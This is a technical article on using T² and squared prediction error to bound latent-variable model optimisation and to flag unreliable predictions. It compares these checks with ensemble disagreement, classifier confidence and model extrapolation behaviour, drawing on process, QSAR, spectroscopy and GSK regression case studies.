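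Inversion starts from the desired outcome. If the prediction is 10 + 2t and the target is 16, the score t must be 3. Multiplying this score by the loadings gives the input (1.73, 1.73, 1.73), with a T² of 3.5. SPE is zero because the method builds the input entirely from the retained component.

With two components and one outcome, many pairs of scores give the same prediction. They form a line called the null space, and an engineer can move along it to find cheaper settings without changing the predicted quality. The search still needs a limit on T², because the line continues far beyond the data.

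*Systematizing product design by latent-variable modeling* (Arnese-Feffin, Facco and colleagues, 2024) traces how later researchers turned inversion into an optimisation problem. If the search varies only the scores, SPE stays at zero and only T² needs a limit. If it varies the inputs, an engineer can bound individual variables more freely, but both SPE and T² need limits.

One example has six past products, five process variables and one quality measure. The search had to keep the first variable at 20 or above and the second at 7 or below. These constraints went against the correlations in the data, and the resulting solution had an SPE far above the limit. Adding the SPE limit to the search produced a new solution that stayed within it.

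### Hard limits and penalties

A hard limit excludes every input beyond it. A penalty instead makes such inputs less attractive. For a maximisation problem, the search maximises

f(x) − γ × T² − δ × SPE

where γ and δ set the strength of the penalties. Arnese-Feffin and colleagues generally prefer penalties for component models because they often allow a direct solution, whereas a hard limit on T² or SPE requires an iterative search. This matters most with hundreds or thousands of variables. In their example, a penalty on SPE and a hard limit on it led to nearly the same inputs.

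The right penalty strength, γ, depends on the predictor. For the prediction 10 + 2t, a γ of 0.6 puts the optimum at a t of 4.33, just inside the T² limit. If the model instead predicts 10 + 4t, the same penalty lets the search reach (4, 4, 4), where T² is 18.5. A steep but mistaken trend can therefore outweigh a penalty, but it cannot push the search past a hard limit. A penalty also pulls the solution towards the average when the target is already well inside the data.

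An engineer can get most of the benefit of both a penalty and hard limits by searching with the penalty and then checking the result against the limits on T² and squared prediction error. If the result exceeds either limit, the engineer can increase the penalty and search again.

Neither approach keeps the optimiser out of the gaps between clusters. Mistry, Letsios and colleagues (2018) point out in *Mixed-Integer Convex Nonlinear Optimization with Gradient-Boosted Trees Embedded* that an SPE penalty ignores them, and suggest solving a separate problem for each cluster.

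### What the limits exclude

In the first worked example, the limits reduce the achievable outcome by 5.1 units if the upward trend continues to (4, 4, 4). If the true outcome peaks earlier, the limits may not reduce it at all, or may prevent a serious mistake. T² and SPE are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which case is true.

Mistry and colleagues varied the weight of an SPE penalty on a 42-input model of catalysts from the chemical company BASF. With a weight of 1, they found a solution with an objective value of 154.8, where higher is better. With a weight of 1,000, the best possible value was 86.0. The stronger penalty therefore lowered the best objective value by at least 44 percent, but these figures don't show how much of that loss was real.

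*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) notes that past experiments often cover high-performing regions poorly, so the best designs may well be outside the data. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2026) identifies the mismatch between training data and near-optimal designs as the main source of optimisation error. A limit on T² or squared prediction error keeps the search away from the least reliable predictions but doesn't provide the missing data.

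Historical data can also mislead an optimiser that stays within the limits. Suppose a controller opens a cooling valve whenever a reactor gets too hot, and heat damages the product. In the records, more cooling goes with worse quality, so a model without temperature as an input may predict that closing the valve will improve quality. A low valve setting is common in the data and is within both limits, but closing the valve on a hot reactor would make the product worse.

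Jaeckle (1998) found that correlations caused by feedback control obscure cause and effect, and concluded that optimising a process from ordinary operating data would be feasible only in exceptional circumstances. An SPE limit can preserve this problem because it requires new settings to follow correlations that may reflect operating habits rather than physics.

### Widening the region with experiments

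Experiments can establish whether a predicted improvement outside the validated region is real. An engineer can start at the constrained optimum, measure the outcome several times and compare the average with the prediction. If the error is acceptable, the next search can extend slightly beyond the current limits. If it isn't, the engineer should add the results to the training data and refit the predictor before trying again. Changing one setting while holding the others fixed also helps to distinguish that setting's effect from correlations created by usual operating habits.

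Refitting the check automatically can widen the region too much. Suppose the engineer runs five successful experiments at (2.52, 2.52, 2.52) and adds them to the 50 reference rows, keeping the original scaling. The estimated variance of the score rises from 2.6 to 4.0, and the upper limit on each input, when all three move together, rises from 2.52 to 3.33. The lower limit falls from −2.52 to −2.87, although none of the new experiments were on that side.

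It's safer to cap each step at a short distance beyond the furthest successful experiment, and to keep the old limit in directions that nobody has tested. The size of the step depends on how serious a failed run would be. A bad batch of concrete in a laboratory does little harm, but a runaway reaction may be unacceptable however unlikely it is.

*Multi-view Bayesian optimisation in an input-output reduced space for engineering design* (2025) automates part of this cycle by refitting a PLS model after each new evaluation. The glider-wing study instead keeps a fixed limit on the distance to the 20 nearest training designs, then uses 60 external test runs to check whether the constraints were strict enough.

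Ma and Zhao argue that predictions may be used to choose what to try, but only measurements should support the final conclusion. They also propose testing the model on the inputs it selects. In each round, the model selects one candidate from a new pool, and the tester measures that candidate and a random one. On machine-learning design tasks where they knew every true outcome, the results of 120 rounds had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with search performance. For R², the usual measure of fit, the correlation was as low as 0.33.

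At two measurements a round, this test needs 240 measurements, which is practical for a computer simulation but rarely for a plant. The result also applies only to the model and candidate pool tested, so the engineer has to confirm the newly selected inputs again after each refit.

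## Testing whether the distances track prediction error

To check whether the predictions a gate withholds are worse than those it releases, the analyst has to compare the distances with the prediction errors on inputs whose outcomes are already known. The gate's false-alarm rate doesn't measure this.

### From sorted errors to a limit

The test needs held-out rows with measured outcomes that played no part in fitting the predictor or the component model. The analyst then takes five steps:

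1. Calculate T², SPE and the absolute prediction error for each held-out row.
2. Sort the rows from the smallest distance to the largest.
3. Accept the rows one at a time in that order, and after each one average the errors of all the rows accepted so far.
4. Plot this average against coverage, the share of rows accepted.
5. Find the largest coverage at which the error is still tolerable. The distance of the last accepted row is the limit.

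If the distance carries no information about error, the curve is roughly flat. If it does, the curve starts low and rises to the average error of the whole set. Suppose 1,000 held-out rows give these results:

| Rows, sorted by T² | Average error in the group | Average error of all rows so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 201–400 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 401–600 | 1.2 | 1.07 |
| 601–800 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
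| 801–1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

With a tolerable error of 1.2, the running average in the last column permits 80 percent coverage. But rows 601 to 800 have an average error of 1.6 and pass only because the lower errors in earlier rows bring the running average down. If each group has to meet the limit on its own, coverage stops at 60 percent. The running average suits a planner who adds up many predictions, for example to estimate a year's output, but someone who acts on each prediction separately needs the error within each group.

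If the error stays tolerable through the last row, the test hasn't reached the edge of the domain, so the limit should be no higher than the largest distance tested.

T² and SPE each need their own curve. Plotting the SPE curve only for rows within the T² limit shows what SPE adds to T². To test the two checks together, the analyst can divide each distance by its limit and sort the rows by the larger of the two ratios.

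A limit chosen from a noisy curve tends to look better than it is, so it needs checking on further data. Sushko (2011) did this for models of chemical toxicity in his doctoral thesis, *Applicability domain of QSAR models*. He chose limits that gave 90 percent accuracy on the training compounds and applied them to a separate test set. Training and test accuracy differed significantly in only 2 of 240 combinations of model and distance, fewer than the 12 or so expected by chance. This suggests that such limits hold for new compounds of the same kind, but it doesn't show that they carry over to a different kind.

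### Why a random split is too easy

A random split draws the held-out rows from the same population as the training rows, so very few are unfamiliar. In the three-input process, input B, (3, 3, 3), has a T² of 10.4. Only about one ordinary input in 800 lies that far out, so a random test set of 1,000 rows would contain one or two such inputs. About ten of the 1,000 rows would exceed a 99 percent limit. A root-mean-square error calculated from ten normally distributed errors has a standard error of about 22 percent, so the right-hand end of the curve is mostly noise.

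Random splits also put near-duplicates in both the training and held-out sets, because chemists often make dozens of variants of one molecule. The held-out variants are then easy to predict and have small distances, so they provide little evidence about molecules from a new series.

The remedy is to hold out whole groups that differ from the rest of the data in the way future inputs are likely to. If a plant changes suppliers, the group is all the data from one supplier. If a process drifts, it is the most recent months. For spectra, the group may be every reading from one instrument, and for molecules, a whole chemical family, often defined by a shared ring structure (a scaffold split). The analyst refits both the predictor and the component model without the group, predicts the group's outcomes, and repeats this for every other group. Since each refit gives slightly different distances,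 it's best to divide each distance by its limit from the same refit before pooling the results.

Data from another source can serve the same purpose. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* added compounds from a different software package to the original test sets of two models of how chemicals accumulate in organisms.

In pooled results, one supplier's material can produce a rising curve by itself if it is both distant and hard to measure, so the analyst should also plot each group separately. If the error rises with distance in only one group out of eight, that is one example of the relationship, however many rows the group contains.

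A bar chart of error by distance band is a simpler alternative to a curve. *Machine Learning for Toxicity Prediction Using Chemical Structures* recommends such bands for monitoring a model and notes that bands with large errors can also help in choosing the next experiments.

### T² and SPE on a new instrument

In *Investigation of Direct Model Transferability Using Miniature Near-Infrared Spectrometers*, Sun, Hsiung and Smith (2019) tested the two distances alongside the prediction error on held-out instruments. They scanned 48 powder mixtures of aspirin, vitamin C, caffeine and two inactive ingredients on three small spectrometers of the same design, with 20 scans per powder on each spectrometer. For every active ingredient and instrument, they fitted a PLS model to 38 powders and used it to predict the other ten from spectra taken on all three instruments.

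The typical error on a different instrument was close to the error on the original one, and always below 5 percent of the average concentration. T² and SPE also stayed close to their usual values, except for one test powder in the aspirin model. All 20 scans of that powder on another instrument had a high T² and a high SPE, which Sun and colleagues link to clearly inaccurate predictions.

A useful gate should do that, but the evidence comes from a single powder. In the other results, small distances went with small errors, so there is almost no data at large distances. The selection method also spread the 38 calibration powders over the range of concentrations, so the test involved little extrapolation in composition. All three researchers worked for Viavi, which makes the spectrometers. They caution that different environments or very uneven materials, such as biological samples, could cause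 larger errors.

Sun and colleagues' second experiment shows why a limit has to be tested with the predictor it will be used with. They trained five classifiers to recognise 46 plastics, then tested them on different samples measured with a different instrument. The best classifier, a hierarchical support vector machine, was right 98.2 percent of the time. A classifier based on PLS was right only 80.2 percent of the time, though choosing its number of components by hand raised this to about 90 percent. A check fitted to these spectra would give each spectrum the same T² and SPE whichever classifier was used, yet the PLS classifier without that adjustment was wrong more than ten times as often as the support vector machine.

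### The GSK comparison

*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (2024) was sponsored by the drug company GSK, which uses a model to predict the yield of vaccine batches from sensors in its fermenters. The researchers wanted to know when to trust such predictions, so they compared methods on five public data sets: California house prices, Boston house prices, the energy efficiency of buildings, abalone, and red wine. They split each data set 7:3 into training and test rows and fitted regression models ranging from linear regression to a small neural network.

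They then sorted the test rows by each measure of unfamiliarity and calculated the running average error. The error threshold was the 25th percentile of the values along this curve, averaged over all the measures. A measure's score was the percentage of test rows it could accept before the running average exceeded the threshold.

| Measure | California | Boston | Energy | Abalone | Wine | Average |
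|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 47.8 | 68.2 | 74.8 | 66.9 | 52.9 | 62.1 |
| Leverage | 67.6 | 60.3 | 26.7 | 57.9 | 27.1 | 47.9 |
| Average distance to five neighbours | 33.3 | 69.1 | 33.4 | 50.1 | 44.5 | 46.1 |
| Separate Bayesian neural network | 66.1 | 40.9 | 55.4 | 26.3 | 34.6 | 44.6 |
| Gaussian process variance | 9.3 | 69.6 | 10.0 | 64.0 | 28.1 | 36.2 |

The ensemble is a bagged version of the predictor, and its disagreement is the standard deviation of its members' predictions. The ensemble accepted 62.1 percent of the test rows on average, compared with 47.9 percent for leverage, which ranks inputs in the same order as T² when every component is kept. But leverage did much better on the California data. These averages come from the paper's table and match its columns. The paper's text gives 63.14 and 45.2 percent instead, but the ensemble's average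 is higher either way.

The threshold depends on which measures were in the comparison, not on a tolerance that a user of the model chose, and the researchers acknowledge that a different threshold could change the ranking. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem with internet traffic classifiers. The best detection method changed with the share of inputs it could reject. Raising that share from 10 to 30 percent improved the detection of unfamiliar traffic by up to 60 percent, while false detections rose by less than 10 percent. Showing the whole curve keeps the ranking from depending on one arbitrary point.

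The GSK study's second score doesn't solve this. It is the area between a smoothed error curve and the average error, regardless of which is higher, so a measure that sorted the rows exactly backwards, with the largest errors first, would score as well as one that sorted them correctly.

The study's random splits also limit its conclusions. GSK says it worries that raw materials, equipment and conditions change, but the study didn't hold out a region of California, a type of building or a group of wines. The results show how well each measure ranks errors among inputs from a familiar source. They don't show which measure would best detect a new raw material, which is the main purpose of T² and SPE.

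### Benchmarks on molecules

The largest comparison on a single data set used the Ames test, which shows whether a chemical causes mutations in bacteria. Twelve research groups submitted 29 models, and the organisers added a consensus model that averaged them. The training set had 4,361 compounds and the test set had 2,181. Sushko, Novotarskyi and colleagues (2010) reported the comparison in *Applicability Domains for Classification Problems*, and Sushko's thesis gives the details.

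Sushko and colleagues scored each measure by the share of test compounds it could accept while keeping 90 percent of the accepted predictions correct, which was their estimate of how well laboratories agree on the Ames test. Measures based on disagreement among the submitted models did best. They could identify 30 to 60 percent of compounds with about that accuracy, which the researchers say could halve the cost of testing.

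Leverage came last of the 14 measures ranked over 20 models. Selecting predictions by leverage didn't raise any model's accuracy to 90 percent at any coverage. Leverage may be better than this ranking suggests, because many of the models were right only about 80 percent of the time, and a measure that raised their accuracy to 88 percent would still score zero. On a second criterion without this cut-off, leverage came eleventh.

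Leverage did better when it was calculated separately for clusters of similar chemicals. It reached 90 percent accuracy for 17 of the 20 models, but it accepted at most 16 percent of the compounds, while one of the disagreement measures accepted 41 to 69 percent. Ordinary leverage may therefore have done worse partly because it measures distance from a single centre.

The top-ranked measures also had an advantage because they used the consensus of all the models, which was itself the most accurate predictor. A developer with one model doesn't have 28 others to compare it with. But Sushko also tested disagreement within a single ensemble of neural networks, and that still ranked above every measure based on inputs alone.

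Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017) extended the comparison to ten chemical data sets and six types of classifier in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*. They compared the classifiers' own confidence estimates with distances to the nearest training molecules. No input distance ever ranked ahead of a confidence measure. They didn't test T² or SPE.

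The difference is clearest for a random forest on Ames data. Klingspohn and colleagues sorted the compounds from the most confident prediction of "mutagenic" to the most confident prediction of "not mutagenic" and calculated the area under the resulting accuracy curve. Assigning the confidences at random would give 0.80, and putting every mistake in the middle, where confidence is lowest, would give 0.96. The forest's own probabilities gave 0.87, while the best input distance gave 0.81.

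The forest's error rate stayed below 10 percent for the 30 percent of compounds with the most confident predictions. Rejecting the least confident 20 percent avoided most of the regions where the error rate exceeded 30 percent. No measure helped much on a liver toxicity data set, because the classifiers were so poor that their confidence was unreliable too.

Klingspohn and colleagues used random partitions for nearly all their data sets, so this result also concerns mostly familiar compounds.

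*On the Development of Descriptor-Based Machine Learning Models for Thermodynamic Properties* (Trinh, Lasala and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for regression on heat and entropy data. Removing the 30 percent of molecules rated most unusual reduced the average test error by a factor of 2.5 when the rating was a random forest's confidence in its predictions. The factor was 1.6 with an isolation forest and 1.1 with nearest neighbours on a two-dimensional map, both of which use only the inputs. The molecules were removed during data preparation, so some of the improvement may come from models that were easier to fit, not just from better identification of molecules with large errors.

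### Why the predictor's own signals rank errors better

Suppose a classifier for the three-input process labels a product "good" when the retained score is above zero and "bad" when it is below. An input at the centre of the data has a T² of zero but lies on the boundary between the labels, so its label is no better than a guess. Input B has a T² of 10.4 and lies far on the "good" side. If the same relationship holds there, B's label is among the most reliable, yet ranking by T² puts it among the least reliable. Klingspohn and colleagues give this as the main reason input distances did badly. They also note that distances become less informative when molecules have hundreds of descriptors.

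Some prediction errors come from errors in the measured outcomes, which no input distance can detect. Sushko looked at compounds that laboratories had tested at least three times. Repeated tests agreed 97 percent of the time for the 150 compounds with the most reliable predictions and 91 percent of the time for the 150 with the least reliable. Disagreement among models partly reflected how hard the compounds were to measure, and even a compound with an ordinary structure can be hard to measure.

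Variables that the predictor ignores, like room temperature in the earlier example, can also raise T² or SPE. They don't change the ensemble members' predictions, so the members continue to agree.

For linear regression on the component scores, however, an ensemble adds almost nothing to T². If an analyst fits many copies of the model to data with fresh noise, the variance of their predictions is proportional to leverage, which increases with T², so disagreement and T² rank the inputs in the same order. Ensembles help with predictors whose uncertainty depends on more than distance from the centre.

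This case also shows that a flat error curve can be correct. With 50 reference rows and one component, the standard deviation of the prediction error is only about 7 percent larger at the T² limit of 7.33 than at the centre. Detecting a difference that small would take roughly 800 test rows at each end, and even then the test wouldn't show whether the linear relationship holds beyond the limit.

Gaussian processes are a partial exception. They predict an outcome with a mean and a variance, and the variance for a new input x is

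k(x, x) − kᵀ(K + αI)⁻¹k

Here the kernel value k(x, x) is the input's similarity to itself, the vector k lists its similarity to each training row, K holds the similarities among the training rows, and α is the noise level. The formula doesn't include the measured outcomes, which affect the variance only through the choice of kernel settings and noise level. The variance therefore behaves much like another distance from the training data, which may be why it did no better than leverage in the GSK comparison.

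A Bayesian neural network gives each weight a probability distribution instead of a single value. The GSK researchers ran theirs 1,000 times per input, drawing new weights each time, and used the standard deviation of the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. This measure accepted 44.6 percent of the test rows when applied to other models' predictions, slightly less than leverage, and 67.9 percent when applied to the network's own. The researchers conclude that the same model should make the prediction and estimate its reliability. However, the two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the second also depends on how accurate the network's own predictions were.

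### Does error have to grow with distance?

Many chemists expect the distances to track prediction error. Robert Sheridan and colleagues argued in 2004 that similarity to the training molecules is a good guide to the accuracy of a QSAR prediction. This view rests on the idea that similar molecules usually have similar effects.

Suppose an outcome changes by at most L per unit of distance, and a model predicts by copying the outcome of the nearest training row. If that row is a distance d away, the error can't exceed L × d, apart from measurement noise. This limit grows with distance, but the actual error may be small at any distance. If L is very large, the limit is too high to be informative even for close neighbours.

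The drug-discovery company Variational AI sets out both sides of the question in *Applicability domains are common in QSAR but irrelevant for conventional ML tasks*. Its researchers predicted how strongly molecules inhibit 37 kinases, a family of enzymes that many cancer drugs target. They used a scaffold split and measured the distance from each test molecule to the nearest training molecule as the share of fragments the two don't have in common.

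The error rose with distance for every algorithm tested, from copying the nearest molecule to deep learning. With a random forest, it also rose with several other measures of distance. Predicted potency was typically wrong by a factor of about 3 close to the training data, 10 farther away, and about 26 at still larger distances. According to Variational AI, chemists can still tell a potent compound from an inactive one when the prediction is off by a factor of 26. A distance limit suitable for fine-tuning a drug would therefore be too strict for an early search.

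Strict limits can also exclude most compounds. Variational AI found that the vast majority of drug-like molecules were further from the tested compounds for common kinases than a typical limit allows. *AmesNet*, which describes a neural network for predicting Ames results, reports that 51 to 85 percent of the compounds in two test sets fell outside common similarity limits. The paper cites the network's performance on these sets as evidence that it generalises to distant compounds. Establishing this requires the accuracy in each distance band, because the nearer compounds may account for much of an overall score.

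Variational AI contrasts models of molecules with image classifiers. It credits one classifier, ResNeXt, with 80.9 percent accuracy on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The probability ResNeXt gave to the correct class was unrelated to an image's pixel distance from the nearest training image. The company concludes that image models extrapolate successfully, and that models of molecules could do the same with better algorithms and more data.

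But the photographs don't show that distance is irrelevant in general. Variational AI also found that two images of the same class were, on average, no closer in pixels than two images of different classes. In the formula, L is enormous, so pixel distance isn't useful for predicting the outcome. The test photographs were far from the training images in pixels, but they belonged to the same collection and the same classes, so the results don't show how the classifier would do on X-rays or drawings.

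The disagreement is therefore largely about which distance to use. Fragment distance is related to what a kinase responds to, whereas pixel distance isn't related to what makes an animal a cat. T² and SPE on a few process variables could behave like either one, depending on how those variables affect the outcome. Even with a sensible distance, how fast error grows depends on the predictor, as Trinh and colleagues note in their review of earlier work on extrapolation, so a curve of error against distance for one predictor can't be used for another.

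### What input distances still add

An ensemble requires the predictor's training data and enough computing power to fit the model many times. A plant that buys a finished model may have neither. T² and SPE need only a set of representative inputs, and each new check takes a few multiplications. The plant can also calculate them for thousands of unlabelled inputs and so detect a shift in the population long before it has enough outcomes to measure the error.

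The distances don't depend on the predictor, which makes them useful when a search tries to maximise the predictor's confidence. *PROFIS* describes a method for designing molecules that searches for candidates a classifier is most certain are active. High confidence can't serve as a safeguard there, because every candidate the search finds will have it. *PROFIS* instead measures the distance from each candidate to its three nearest training molecules.

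A predictor's confidence curves also need to be tested on unfamiliar groups. Sushko applied one Ames model to a catalogue of 228,899 compounds from the supplier Enamine. Based on disagreement within the model's ensemble, only about 5 percent of the predictions qualified as at least 90 percent accurate, compared with 25 percent in the original data. The drop makes sense because the catalogue compounds are more varied, but the 90 percent figure came from the original data, and nobody had measured the catalogue compounds to check whether it still applied.

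To test whether T² and SPE are worth keeping alongside an ensemble, the analyst can hold out whole groups, sort their rows into bands of similar ensemble disagreement, and compare the errors of near and distant rows within each band. Suppose that, where the ensemble members agree closely, the average error is 1.0 for rows within both limits and 2.5 for rows outside them. The distances then help identify errors that disagreement alone does not, and the gate should use both distance and disagreement. If the two averages are the same in every band and every held-out group, the distances don't improve the ranking of errors for the kinds of change tested, though an operator may still want them to trace a flag to a particular sensor.

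## What the checks miss when a model extrapolates smoothly

The tests in the previous section require inputs with measured outcomes. Beyond those inputs, a model still returns a number, usually by extrapolating smoothly from the pattern it fitted. Its output doesn't show where the data ended. T² and SPE can show that an input is far from the data, but not whether the true outcome continues the fitted pattern there.

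### How different models continue

Suppose we train four models on reference data for the three-input process. In these data, the outcome is close to 10 + 2t, where t is the retained score and ranges from −3.5 to 3.5. An engineer requests a prediction at (11.55, 11.55, 11.55), where t is 20. SPE is zero and T² is 154 for all four models.

| Model | Continuation beyond the data | Prediction at t = 20 |
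|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | The fitted slope | 50 |
| ReLU network | A straight line, with a slope learned from the data | 50 if the slope is 2, 42 if it is 1.5 |
| Tree ensemble | A constant | About 17 |
| Gaussian process with a Gaussian kernel | Back to the average outcome | 10 |

A decision tree divides the input space into regions and predicts one value for each. The outermost regions have no outer limit, so the prediction stays the same however far an input moves out within one of them. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TabularMath*, tested this on tables made from school maths problems, using a program to calculate every outcome exactly. They trained models on the rows with lower outcomes and tested them on the top fifth. Four tree ensembles got at most 0.2 percent of the answers right to the nearest whole number. Their R² was typically worse than if they had always predicted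 the largest training outcome.

Like the ReLU autoencoders described earlier, other ReLU networks soon become linear beyond the training data. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fitted straight lines to trained networks' predictions along directions outwards from the origin. The fits had an R² above 0.99, even when the networks had learned curved functions. The networks therefore extrapolated squares, square roots and cosines badly. They extrapolated linear functions well if the training data covered every direction around the origin, but much less well if one input was constant or some inputs were always positive in training.

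A classifier becomes overconfident far from its training data if its scores keep growing linearly. Suppose scaling an input by a factor α gives two classes scores of 2α and α. The probability of the first class is then 1/(1 + e^−α), which is 73 percent when α is 1 and 99.3 percent when α is 5. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence rises this way in almost every direction under a mild condition on the network. A rule that rejects low-confidence predictions would therefore accept the most distant inputs.

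A Gaussian process predicts from the new input's similarity to each training row. Its mean prediction, without measurement noise, is

kᵀK⁻¹y

where k lists those similarities, K is the matrix from the previous section's variance formula, and y lists the outcomes, here measured from their average. With a Gaussian kernel, every entry of k approaches zero as the input moves away, so the prediction returns to the average outcome. The variance rises to its maximum at the same time. How soon this happens depends on the kernel's width. A linear kernel doesn't decay at all, and a Gaussian process that uses one continues along a straight line.

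### Networks that drift towards a constant

Other experiments seem to contradict straight-line extrapolation. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested image and text networks on eight data sets, with unfamiliar inputs such as blurred faces, drawings of familiar objects and skin lesions from patients in other countries. As the inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data, the predictions moved towards a constant. This constant was usually close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. For a network trained on squared error, that prediction is the average outcome.

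Kang and colleagues attribute the drift to weaker signals inside the network. A trained network's weights respond mainly to patterns in the training data. An unfamiliar image matches those patterns less well, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the network's fixed bias terms determine more of the output.

The two sets of results involve different kinds of distance. Xu and colleagues, like Hein and colleagues, let the input grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues used images that were unfamiliar in content, not larger in scale. Pixel values have a fixed range, and Hein and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't directly apply to images. The same network can show both behaviours. In a ReLU network without bias terms, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies the output by 10, so even an image with a weak signal would produce a large output if its pixel values could grow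 far enough. For a few process variables with no upper bound, the straight lines are probably the better guide to how the network extrapolates.

The drift doesn't always occur, even for images. A network that estimated age from faces drifted towards the constant when Kang and colleagues blurred the photographs, but moved away from it when they added speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for noisier faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The evidence from product reviews is also weaker than it looks, because the unfamiliar set contained only reviews the network had misclassified, and networks are often less confident about such cases anyway.

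Where the drift does occur, developers can use it to make a network cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible decision, which was 1 for choosing the right class, −4 for choosing a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, choosing one without looking at the image earns −3.5 on average. As images became less familiar, the predicted rewards for choosing a class moved towards this average, so the system abstained more often, while an ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

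How a network extrapolates depends strongly on its design. Layer normalisation, for example, rescales the values within a layer to a standard average and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that an infinitely wide network with one such step has a bounded average output, however far the input is from the data. In experiments, small networks without the step continued the local trend, while those with it soon levelled off.

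A bounded output can prevent a controller from receiving an absurdly large number, but it can still be inaccurate. Ziomek and colleagues used one data set that followed a straight line, and a network that levels off is wrong wherever that line continues. The guarantee also depends on how training proceeds. Ziomek and colleagues show that other networks with layer normalisation could fit the same data equally well and still have unbounded outputs.

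Newer models for tabular data follow trends better. Cheng and colleagues found that TabPFN v2.5, a pretrained network for small tables, had a median R² of 0.76 on outcomes that were nearly all above the training range. But it got only 7.8 percent of the answers exactly right, and giving it 16 times as many rows raised that by 0.4 percentage points. Whether this is good enough depends on how much error the user can tolerate.

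### Inputs A and B with different outcomes

A linear model predicts an outcome of 10 + 2t. Input B from the earlier examples, (3, 3, 3), has a t of 5.2 and a predicted outcome of 20.4. Input A, (1, 1, 1), has a t of 1.7 and a predicted outcome of 13.5. The table shows two possible outcomes for each input.

| Input | What the outcome does | Prediction | True outcome | Error | T² | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
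| B | Follows the trend | 20.4 | 20.4 | 0 | 10.4 | Flags |
| B | Levels off at t = 3 | 20.4 | 16.0 | 4.4 | 10.4 | Flags |
| A | Follows the trend | 13.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 1.2 | Passes |
| A | An unmeasured change adds 5 | 13.5 | 18.5 | 5.0 | 1.2 | Passes |

The gate withholds a correct prediction if the trend continues to B, but prevents an error of 4.4 if the response levels off. T² is 10.4 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

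The model's own error bar doesn't help much. With 50 reference rows and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the 95 percent interval for a new measurement is about ±2.1 at A and ±2.2 at B. The interval is only about 9 percent wider at B because it is calculated as if the straight line held everywhere. If the response levels off, the error at B is about twice the half-width of the interval.

The reference data would barely show the levelling. Only about 3 percent of ordinary inputs have a score t above 3, so one or two of the 50 rows would be in that range. Their outcomes would be about 1.2 below the line on average, which is hard to distinguish from noise. The gate also passes some of the affected predictions, because the T² limit of 7.33 allows scores up to 4.37, where the error is 2.7.

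Biologists can predict a lake's chlorophyll, an indicator of algae, from its phosphorus. In *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) show a straight line, fitted on logarithmic scales, that predicts chlorophyll well in lakes with moderate phosphorus but poorly in those with very little or very much. They use the largest leverage among the fitted lakes to mark the edge of the data. The region beyond that edge does contain bad predictions, but we know this because someone measured chlorophyll in the extreme lakes. Their leverage would have been the same if the line had fit them too.

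Bartley and colleagues extend the leverage check to models that predict several outcomes together, using the variance of the predictions. That variance also comes from the fitted model, so it can flag a lake whose inputs are far from the training data but can't show that the true relationship departs from the fitted one there.

### Wrong predictions that pass both limits

In the last row of the table, the gate releases the prediction for A even though its error of 5 is larger than the error at B.

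An unmeasured change of this kind could easily happen in a factory. Vaccine production at GSK prompted *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*. The fermenter sensors there measure variables such as dissolved oxygen, pressure and temperature. A new raw material could change the yield without moving any of these readings outside their usual pattern.

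The relationship between the inputs and the outcome can also change. *Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) warns that tree ensembles can perform poorly after an owner enlarges a solar plant, as the plant degrades, or in unfamiliar weather. If the model's inputs are all weather measurements, a check on them can detect only the unfamiliar weather. If the owner adds 30 percent more panels, the same sunshine produces 30 percent more power. The old model's forecasts are then about 23 percent too low, but T² and SPE don't change.

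Sometimes the error affects only a small part of the accepted region. Suppose the outcome drops by 5 when t is between 1.7 and 1.8, perhaps because the machine vibrates at those settings. Only about 1.4 percent of ordinary inputs fall in this band, so there is about an even chance that it contains none of the 50 reference rows. Input A, with a t of 1.73, is in the band and passes the checks. More held-out rows would eventually reveal this problem, but last year's data cannot reveal the effect of a raw material introduced since then.

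Inputs within their training ranges can also lead to outcomes beyond any in the training data. In the tables that Cheng and colleagues tested, 96 percent of the test outcomes exceeded every training outcome. Yet 82 percent of the test rows had every main input within its training range, so a range check on those inputs would pass them. Cheng and colleagues didn't calculate T² or SPE, which might have flagged some unusual combinations of inputs.

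An adversary who can choose the inputs may find some that stay within both limits but still produce wrong predictions. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2021) treats such errors separately from those caused by natural changes in the data.

### Why the input alone cannot settle the question

Suppose two plants have identical reference data and identical models, but beyond t = 3.5 the response keeps rising in one and levels off in the other. If both measure input B, the prediction is right in only one of them. Any check calculated from that input, the training data and the fitted model gives the same result in both plants, so no choice of limit can separate the two cases.

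The argument also applies to other signals that depend only on the input and on what the model learned, such as ensemble disagreement, a classifier's confidence and a network's internal features. These signals can rank errors better than distance does when the new inputs resemble the labelled data used to test the signals, but they can't show how the outcome behaves where nobody has measured it.

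For A, the same three input values can have an outcome of 13.5 one day and 18.5 the next because something outside the inputs has changed. Even unlimited old data at those values wouldn't show which outcome applies today.

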